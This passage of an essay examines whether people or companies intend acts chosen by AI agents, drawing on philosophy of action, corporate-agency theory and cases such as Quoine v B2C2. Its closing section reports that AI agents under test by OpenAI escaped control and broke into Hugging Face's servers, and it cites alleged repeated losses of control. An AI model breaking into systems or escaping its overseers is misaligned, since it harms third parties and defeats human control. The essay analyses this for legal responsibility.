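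Ward and colleagues deliberately set aside intentions for the future and intentions as mental states. Their definition can therefore identify the subagent's purpose in ordering, but cannot by itself show that the subagent was ever settled on ordering from Kestrel. Williams and Sen Sharma and colleagues have since looked for such mental states inside models, while Gervais and Nay have continued to study behaviour.

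### What the definition implies about Mara

The full definition also allows for chance and for people who act for several reasons at once. Ward and colleagues use "setting" to mean one complete way that chance could turn out. Someone intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if three conditions hold.

1. The outcome belongs to some set of outcomes, and the setting belongs to the set of settings chosen for that outcome.
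2. Some alternative would have at least as high an expected value as the chosen course if, in the chosen settings, those outcomes were guaranteed to be what they are under the chosen course.
3. No smaller set of outcomes or settings would be enough.

The calculation uses the person's own model of what causes what, which matters because people can fail to recognize what they are affecting. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Louis plans to kill his uncle and, on the way, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian.

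On Monday, Mara can either send the instruction or not. Suppose again that cartons are worth 10 to her, and that sending costs her 2 and not sending costs nothing. Suppose also that her model contains only her message and whether cartons arrive. Sending yields 8, but not sending would yield 10 if the cartons were guaranteed, so she intends to get cartons. She has no intention about Kestrel, because nothing in her model represents a supplier.

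Now suppose her model includes the supplier, and she thinks each of the five has a one-in-five chance of getting the order. Sending the message still yields 8. If she doesn't send it but an order is guaranteed in the setting where the agent would have picked Kestrel, the expected value is only 0.2 × 10 = 2. Guaranteeing an order in three suppliers' settings raises this to 6, and in four to 8. Four is therefore the fewest settings that make not sending as good as sending, and Kestrel's can be one of them. Since the agent did pick Kestrel, it follows that Mara intentionally caused the use of Kestrel.

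The same reasoning would have applied to any other supplier the agent picked, so this is a weak sense of intending Kestrel. Ward and colleagues illustrate their use of settings with a spy who signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. The spy knows where the mines are, whereas Mara does not know on Monday which supplier the agent will pick, but the definition does not require her to.

The result also depends on where the supplier appears in Mara's model. Ward and colleagues prove that a person can intend an outcome only if it lies on a causal path from their decision to something they value. If Mara thinks of the supplier's name as an invoice detail that makes no difference to whether cartons arrive, it is not on such a path, and she does not intend it. This model fits her best because she had not considered any supplier on Monday. The definition then leads to the same conclusion as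 the argument about the twenty orders, that she did not intend this one.

### If the subagent intends the order, and if it doesn't

If the subagent has intentions, then at 03:12 it has a proximal intention to order from Kestrel. Mara aims to keep the warehouse stocked but has no intention about Kestrel, just as Ludwig's investor does not acquire a human proxy's intention to buy particular stocks. The subagent could have its intention without knowing about Mara's aim.

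If the subagent has no intentions, there is no proximal intention behind the order, and it resembles the output of a tool. It is still not an accident, because Mara set the software to work to get cartons. But the order need not be entirely her own intentional act. People usually get the credit for what they do with tools, even though they can use a tool without intending the specific result. A photographer who leaves a motion-triggered camera in a wood can truthfully say, "I took that picture of a fox", without having intended to photograph that fox, or any fox.

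### Acting on somebody else's intention

Both possibilities assume that a party has to act on its own intention or on none. Abraham Roth, a philosopher who works on shared agency, argues that one person can act directly on another's intention. People who decide on Monday to do something on Thursday can usually rely on that decision without going through the reasons again. Roth thinks another person's decision can sometimes play the same role. The other person must have the authority to settle what one is to do, and one must be entitled to rely on their judgement. For example, when a navigator decides on the coast road, the driver can turn left without a view about which road is better.

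On this account, the subagent could act on Mara's intention to get cartons without having its own intention to keep the warehouse stocked. That would connect the order to her more closely than if she had merely set events in motion. But the driver still has to turn the wheel at the right moment, and the navigator's decision does not specify how far to turn it. Similarly, Mara's intention does not specify Kestrel, so the subagent would not give her a proximal intention to order from Kestrel by acting on it directly.

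Software can easily rely on someone else's decision without reopening it, and the programming model that kept rereading its list of jobs did something very similar. Authority and entitlement are harder to extend to software. A driver who follows the navigator can be justified in doing so, and can object if the navigator chooses a flooded road. If the subagent only processes text, it is unclear what it would mean for it to be entitled to rely on Mara. Roth's idea therefore seems to require that the party acting on the intention be able to respond to reasons. That party need not be human, but whether the subagent qualifies is almost as controversial as whether it has intentions.

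The subagent would also have ordered the cartons if Mara had changed her mind and told nobody. A human assistant would have done the same, so the problem is not specific to software.

An account of vicarious action requires less of whoever carries out the task. On this account, when one party acts because another has demanded it, the purpose of the act is that of whoever made the demand. A soldier who moves crates from one shed to another on a captain's orders may have no idea why, and we would have to ask the captain. Similarly, the purpose of the Kestrel order is to keep the wholesaler's warehouse stocked, and this is Mara's purpose whether or not the subagent has any purposes.

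This account doesn't seem to require a human executant, because the soldier doesn't need to share the captain's purpose or even know it. But the soldier does intend to move the crates. If vicarious action has to be an action by the executant, the subagent must at least be able to act, which again depends on whether it can intend anything. If vicarious action doesn't have to be an action by the executant, the account also covers the heating timer, because the purpose of lighting the boiler at six belongs to the person who set the timer. Either way, Mara's having the purpose doesn't mean that she intended the order from Kestrel, just as the captain may not have intended the soldier to start with the crate nearest the door.

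## What an organization intends when its AI agents choose the acts

The wholesaler would still have to pay Kestrel if Mara resigned on Friday. So even if Mara did not intend the Kestrel order, the wholesaler might have. A company has no brain, so philosophers who think that companies have intentions usually look for them in how the company reaches its decisions. On that approach, a company might intend an act that none of its employees intends. But the approach might also require an employee to carry out the step that the wholesaler now leaves to software.

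### Acts that carry out company policy

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that every company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organization chart, rules for recognizing which decisions count as the company's, and the company's basic policies. When people make a decision through this structure and the decision carries out those policies, the company acts for reasons of its own. French thought this was enough for the company to act intentionally.

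In one of French's examples, Gulf Oil decides to join a uranium cartel, and one executive votes in favour because he has taken a bribe. He is to blame for that, but it is Gulf Oil that joins the cartel, and the bribe is not its reason for joining.

The Kestrel order seems to pass French's test. The wholesaler has a policy of keeping its warehouse stocked and lets the operations director decide how. The order carried out that policy within a budget that Mara had authority to set. All of this could be true without anyone thinking of Kestrel. But French also relies on Davidson's point that an act may be intentional under only some descriptions. Because the policy is about keeping stock, the wholesaler intentionally ordered cartons, but the policy gives no reason to say that the wholesaler intentionally chose Kestrel.

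French describes the structure as combining the acts and intentions of human beings into a company decision, but no human being was acting at 03:12. The last human contribution was Mara's instruction on Monday. French's account therefore fits best if that instruction was the company's decision and the order merely carried it out.

French's test also makes it easy for a company to disown what it does. If the wholesaler's handbook forbids false invoices and the agent accepts one, then on this test the wholesaler did not accept it intentionally, because the agent violated policy. That would be hard to believe if the directors had known for a year that the agent accepted false invoices every month. French could reply that a company's real policy is the one it follows in practice, but then we need a way to infer a company's policy from its practice.

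### Decisions that come out of an accepted procedure

Bratman extended his planning theory to institutions in *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022). He begins with rules of procedure that enough of the people involved accept, such as a rule that the operations director decides on purchases up to £50,000. When people follow such a rule, the result can be an intention of the institution. It must play roughly the role that an intention plays for a person, so staff treat the matter as settled, work out the means, and avoid decisions that would conflict with it. The staff need not like the result. Bratman also holds that an institution can have intentions without the large web of beliefs and other attitudes that Davidson thought anything with intentions must have.

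What the wholesaler intends in the Kestrel order therefore depends on which procedures its staff accept. If Mara uses the AI agent on her own initiative, as she might use a spreadsheet, the procedure produces only her instruction. The wholesaler then has the same intention as Mara, which leaves the means open.

But the board may have adopted a rule that any order the purchasing software enters within its ceiling counts as the wholesaler's decision. When the subagent enters "Kestrel, 6,000" at 03:11, the wholesaler has then made a decision about Kestrel by an accepted procedure. The accounting system reserves £11,400, and at six o'clock the warehouse manager starts clearing space. It would be natural to say that the wholesaler intended to buy 6,000 cartons from Kestrel, and that at 03:12 it intended to do so immediately, which would be a proximal intention that nobody who works there had.

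This goes further than Bratman, whose book is about how human beings organize themselves. It also depends on people treating the entry as settled, and nobody is awake to do that at 03:11. A defender could reply that a human night clerk's entry also counts as the company's decision before any colleague has seen it, because colleagues are disposed to act on it when they arrive. That reply seems reasonable, provided that colleagues do act on the software's entries without deciding the matter again.

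### Roles, authority and a club that hires staff

Ludwig gives a different explanation, based on authority. Some things, such as a banknote or a king in chess, can serve their function only because people accept that they have it. Ludwig calls this a status function. It is a status role if the person who has it must perform it by acting intentionally, as a judge or a professor does. In the cases that matter for organizations, the person in the role is also among those who accept the arrangement.

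A company's spokesperson has a role of this kind. In the simplest case, the company gives her a message and she delivers it to an audience that recognizes her role. Her words then count as the company's announcement. If a stranger read out the same message, the company would not have announced anything. Similarly, a client can sell a house by having a lawyer sign the papers.

Authority can also pass down a chain. A company may authorize a manager to hire people, some of whom will also represent the company. Ludwig argues that all the members of an organization remain agents of what the last person in the chain does, because they have all accepted the structure. A new employee accepts it on joining, as people accept a contract without reading the fine print. An organization can therefore act without all its members knowing about it, which is how a wholesaler could order cartons through a night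 clerk while the directors slept.

The more freedom people in the chain have, the less the organization does intentionally. Ludwig imagines a club that decides to hire office staff and leaves the hiring to its president, who picks John Smith and Mary Jones. The club has hired them, but its members never shared an intention to hire those two. Ludwig allows that somebody might still say, "The club intentionally hired Smith and Jones." This could mean that the club intentionally hired staff, or that the president, acting for the club, intentionally hired those two.

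"The wholesaler intentionally bought from Kestrel" can be read in the same two ways. If it means that the wholesaler intentionally bought cartons, it is true. If it means that somebody acting for the wholesaler intentionally chose Kestrel, it can be true only if something in the president's position can choose intentionally.

### Whether software can hold a role

To hold the kind of role Ludwig describes, the subagent would have to accept it and exercise it intentionally. Whether AI agents can intend anything is disputed, but acceptance would be a problem even if they can. A new clerk can turn the job down, and accepts it by signing a contract and turning up, whereas the subagent starts when the main agent starts it.

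Ludwig does mention that people can be given the role of prisoner of war without accepting it. Their captors assign the status and enforce its rules by threatening punishment. This example doesn't help much with software that makes purchases, because software has no liberty or wages to lose, and because a prisoner of war doesn't act on the captors' behalf.

A closer comparison is a guardian whom a court appoints to manage a child's property. Ludwig says that the guardian acts for the child but is not the child's proxy, and that we would not say the child buys and sells the assets. The child never authorized the guardian. In the wholesaler's case, the company did give its authorization, but there is no party that could accept it.

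If the subagent cannot hold a role, it might still have a status function, as a royal seal does. People accept that a document with the seal on it is the king's, and this doesn't require any acceptance by the seal itself. The wholesaler and its suppliers can likewise accept that any order from the wholesaler's account is the wholesaler's order. The chain of authority then ends with Mara, who uses software to place orders. This is probably the best way to apply Ludwig's theory to agents that cannot hold roles, and it preserves the ordinary view that the wholesaler bought 6,000 cartons from Kestrel.

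A seal, however, doesn't choose which documents to mark. Ludwig explains choices like the president's by assigning them to someone in a role. If nobody in a role chose Kestrel, the wholesaler placed the order, but nobody chose Kestrel on the wholesaler's behalf.

The difference could also affect who loses money. If Mara wrote "not Kestrel" and a human assistant ordered from Kestrel anyway, the assistant would have exceeded the authority she gave, and the wholesaler might be able to disown the order. If the software is more like a seal, it had no authority to exceed, and the wholesaler used faulty equipment. Kestrel would then have a good argument that the wholesaler should bear the cost.

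### When there is no purchasing clerk

Perhaps a purchasing clerk placed the wholesaler's orders until last year. The table compares the clerk with the software on each account.

| | A clerk chooses Kestrel | The subagent chooses Kestrel |
|---|---|---|
| **French** | The wholesaler intentionally orders cartons, through a clerk who carries out its policy | The wholesaler intentionally orders cartons, but the last human step is Mara's instruction |
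| **Bratman** | The wholesaler can intend to buy from Kestrel, because staff accept the clerk's entry as its decision | The same, but only if staff accept the software's entries in that way |
| **Ludwig** | The wholesaler buys from Kestrel, and the clerk intentionally chooses Kestrel for it | The wholesaler buys from Kestrel, but nobody intentionally chooses Kestrel unless the subagent can |

On all three accounts, the wholesaler can still order cartons without the clerk. But the clerk's proximal intention was useful for more than placing the order, because the clerk formed it in light of everything else they knew about the business, including any news that the largest customer was switching to reusable crates. The clerk could also refuse a false invoice, and could explain a week later why Kestrel had seemed the best choice.

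This matters for Grace Paterson's account, which Altner and Rachar (2024) summarize in their *Introduction* to an issue of *Social Theory and Practice*. Paterson argues that a principal is responsible for a proxy's act as if the principal had performed it, provided that the principal authorized the proxy and the act is coherent from the principal's perspective. If the customer had agreed to switch to crates, the Kestrel order would still have been authorized but would no longer have been coherent with the wholesaler's plans. A good clerk helped keep the company's acts coherent without needing written instructions to do so.

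Records can supply some of the information the clerk had. Yao proposes that courts use the log of an agent's interactions to find where it departed from what the user had authorized. A log of the Kestrel order would show which suppliers the subagent compared. But nobody at the wholesaler considered whether buying from Kestrel was a good idea, so the log could not include that judgment.

Herlinde Pauer-Studer, whose work Altner and Rachar also summarize, argues that companies can be responsible agents without having mental states. To be one, a company needs procedures and practices that give its workers a consistent professional identity that makes sense to them. The wholesaler may still meet this condition, since Mara and her colleagues work there. In a company with no people in operating roles, nobody would have such an identity. Such companies are already possible. Gervais and Nay report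 that several US states allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight.

### Trades that nobody knew about

Courts have already had to decide what a company knew when its software made a contract with no human involved at the time. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program. B2C2's program sold Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate because of an error in Quoine's software, which RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* calls catastrophic. Quoine reversed the trades. According to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for doing so.

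Quoine had argued that the traders on the other side were mistaken, since they would never have agreed to such prices. Under the doctrine of unilateral mistake, a court can set a contract aside if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it. In some cases it is enough that the other party ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

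The Singapore Court of Appeal first held that the parties had made contracts, although they had not known beforehand that they would trade or on what terms. It relied on an English case about software that issued insurance policies automatically. Those policies bound the insurers even while the insurers were unaware of them, because the insurers had chosen to do business this way.

To decide whether B2C2 had the required knowledge, the majority looked to the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same input should always produce the same output. This let the judges work backwards from what the program did to what its programmer had set it to do, and ask why. They asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether the programmer was trying to take advantage of this. The programmer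 did not need to have foreseen the exact mistake. The judges also counted anything that the programmer or the person running the program learned before the contract was made. They found that B2C2 did not have the required knowledge.

The approach would be easy to apply if Kestrel misprinted its carton price as 19p and the subagent bought 6,000 cartons for £1,140. This would be a clearer case for the doctrine than *Quoine*, because price is a term of the contract, and the majority in *Quoine* thought the traders had not been mistaken about a term. If Mara knew nothing about the misprint, the order would probably stand. If she heard about it on Wednesday and left the agent running in the hope of a bargain, she would count as knowing about the mistake, even though she was asleep when the subagent ordered.

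It is less clear who the programmer is. Engineers at another company trained the model, and Mara wrote one sentence. The Singapore Court of Appeal's phrase "the person running the algorithm" describes Mara better than the engineers, because they know nothing about Kestrel.

The larger problem is that an AI agent may choose differently when it gets the same instruction twice. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers what happens to the doctrine when such systems make contracts without human involvement, and connects this to the "black box problem", that people cannot easily find out why these systems do what they do. The obstacle seems to be unpredictability more than randomness. Even if the subagent always chose Kestrel on the same facts, that would not show that Mara or the engineers had set it to choose Kestrel.

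The ruling that there was a contract applies fairly well to AI agents, because it depends on the parties' choice to trade through programs. The judges added that the parties had accepted the results at least as long as the programs stayed within their set parameters. For an AI agent, the closest equivalents to those parameters are its instruction and its spending ceiling, and the Kestrel order stayed within both.

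The ruling on knowledge is a poor fit for AI agents. The subagent might write in its notes, "19p is probably a typo, so order before they correct it." If only human knowledge counted, the wholesaler would be treated as unaware of the mistake and could keep the cartons. Any company could then avoid the doctrine by letting an agent do its buying. The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, whom the Singapore Court of Appeal quotes, had already raised a similar worry about ordinary trading programs.

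One solution is to treat the company as knowing what is in the subagent's notes. Another is to ask what a reasonable buyer would have realized on seeing the price. Jonathan Mance, the judge who dissented in *Quoine*, favoured this kind of approach. The majority thought it artificial to imagine "another last look" at the terms when the parties had arranged to trade without one. That argument is good for B2C2's program, which could only apply its rules, but weaker for an AI agent, which looks at the price before ordering and may be able to recognize a misprint.

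### Finding a company's intention in its systems

Elise Bant, an Australian legal scholar, offers a more general way to decide what a company intends. In *Catching the corporate conscience*, she argues against identification theory, under which a company has a state of mind only if an individual who counts as its directing mind has it. Under that theory, the wholesaler knew no more about the order at 03:12 than Mara did. Bant's alternative, "systems intentionality", is that a company's state of mind shows in its systems, policies and practices.

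This offers an answer to the problem of the handbook that forbids false invoices, because how the wholesaler actually buys things matters, not what its handbook says. In an article published by ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, Bant says that replacing the board will not fix a delinquent company unless the company also changes its systems.

The model has had some success in court. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), the High Court of Australia ruled on a college that had removed two checks from its enrolment system. According to Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, the checks were meant to reduce known risks that students would be exploited. The judges unanimously found that the college had acted unconscionably and that its chief executive was liable as an accessory.

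Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, describes Australian corporate law as "undergoing a quiet revolution" and says that the High Court endorsed the model. Only two judges cited the model in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), each in separate reasons, according to Bant's own description on the University of Western Australia's page about the case. The case concerned people who had redesigned a system, not software that made choices nobody had foreseen. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, sees an implicit move in the same direction in English law, but thinks it still lacks a stable framework for fault spread across an organization.

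Altner and Rachar report that some philosophers who are sceptical about group minds question whether crediting groups with capacities of their own explains anything more. These sceptics would probably say of Bant's model that "the company intended this" adds nothing to "the company ran a system that predictably did this". If they are right, the model does not distinguish intending a result from merely foreseeing it.

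The college case suggests that an organization's purpose can show in why it changed its system. The college removed the checks in order to gain from their absence, whereas another college might never have thought of having them. Both systems could produce the same number of exploited students, but only the first college's history is evidence of a purpose. Similarly, if the wholesaler's software used to reject any invoice that didn't match the goods, and Mara switched this off because it was blocking the cheapest deals, that would be strong evidence that the wholesaler intended to benefit from false invoices, even if nobody knew which supplier would send one.

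The model is harder to apply when the company did not design the system. The firm that supplies the wholesaler's agent might update it overnight, and the new version might start accepting false invoices that the old one refused. The wholesaler's purchasing system would then behave differently, but it is hard to believe that the wholesaler's intentions would have changed before anyone there knew. They might change later if somebody noticed the false invoices and decided to keep the new version.

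Under the model, the wholesaler in the original case intends to buy cartons from whichever supplier suits it. A system with five acceptable suppliers shows no particular preference for Kestrel, so the wholesaler's intention is as open as Mara's unless its systems favour Kestrel in some way.

Governments may find the model useful for the same reason as companies. Bant's *Rethinking Public Responsibility* applies it to public bodies as they automate more of their work. One example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. When software produces demands on a large scale, a search for an official who intended a particular one is unlikely to succeed.

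### Holding a company to an act it did not intend

Much of the law can deal with the Kestrel order without deciding whether the wholesaler intended it. Gervais and Nay argue that courts have never used intent merely to describe someone's state of mind. In contract law, intent helps to separate binding agreements from casual talk. In criminal law, it helps to determine how much blame someone deserves, and elsewhere it can trigger duties to take care.

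They illustrate the point about contracts with *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case. Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced it because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to think he was serious. Kestrel is in a similar position to the buyer, since it received what looked like a genuine order.

American statutes on electronic transactions go further and recognize contracts that an "electronic agent" makes without human review at the time. In Gervais and Nay's analysis, the decision to use the system for transactions supplies the necessary intent. For the wholesaler, this would be Mara's decision on Monday morning. The rule is sensible, because Kestrel needs to know that it will get paid. But it makes the Monday decision sufficient for a contract, so it doesn't support the claim that Mara or the wholesaler intended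 to buy from Kestrel.

Other rules have similar results. The law of agency often binds principals to acts that they did not foresee or want. Employers are usually liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but not for those committed on a "frolic" unconnected with the job. Yao suggests treating some AI agents' departures from their tasks as frolics. Yao also describes a California statute, AB 316, that bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence.

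Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite, compare AI programs to agents that create risks but have no intentions. They say the law can deal with such agents either by ascribing an intention to them or by holding somebody to a standard of reasonable behaviour. A standard of behaviour seems better suited to the wholesaler, because a court doesn't need a theory of corporate minds to decide whether Mara set a sensible ceiling and whether anyone checked the orders.

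These rules work less well in criminal law, where the degree of blame often depends on whether someone acted with purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Deciding to use purchasing software does not show that someone's purpose was to evade tax. Gervais and Nay therefore propose a limited use of recklessness and endangerment offences against people who deploy AI systems. They also argue against making AI systems legal persons, since existing rules can attribute the systems' acts to human principals.

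### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to declare OpenAI a public nuisance and order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

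OpenAI gave the agents a task that involved hacking, but according to KQED, they "were not told to leave the building" or to break into another company's servers. The break-in therefore resembles an order from a forbidden supplier more than the Kestrel order. On French's account, the break-in was OpenAI's intentional act only if OpenAI's policy included breaking into other companies' systems. On Ludwig's account, the agents did not act as OpenAI's proxies, because OpenAI had not authorized the break-in. Garcia-Godinez would add that OpenAI could not have authorized a crime even if it had tried.

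California's case does not depend on showing that OpenAI intended the break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. These claims are about what people at OpenAI knew and how they ran their tests, and none requires that anyone at the company had Hugging Face in mind.

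Intention is still relevant to the case, because the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections from models during training and experiments. This resembles the college's removal of its checks, and Bant might see it as evidence of OpenAI's state of mind. But a college that removes a safeguard to enrol more students profits when the safeguard is missing, whereas OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from an attack on Hugging Face. A laboratory may also need to remove protections to find out what a model can do. If true, the allegation shows that OpenAI intended to test unprotected models and, at most, knowingly risked something like the break-in.

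The California Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If most of those incidents happened before July, they would be strong evidence that the company should have foreseen something like the break-in. If most happened afterwards, or if OpenAI discovered them only later, they would be better evidence of how dangerous its testing still is. The alleged warning signs in the weeks before the break-in are more directly relevant to foreseeability, if California can prove them.

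OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone reports that Pusateri also said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The point about other laboratories could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were no worse than normal. But it also makes the break-in harder to call unforeseeable, since a careful company would prepare for a problem familiar to the whole industry.
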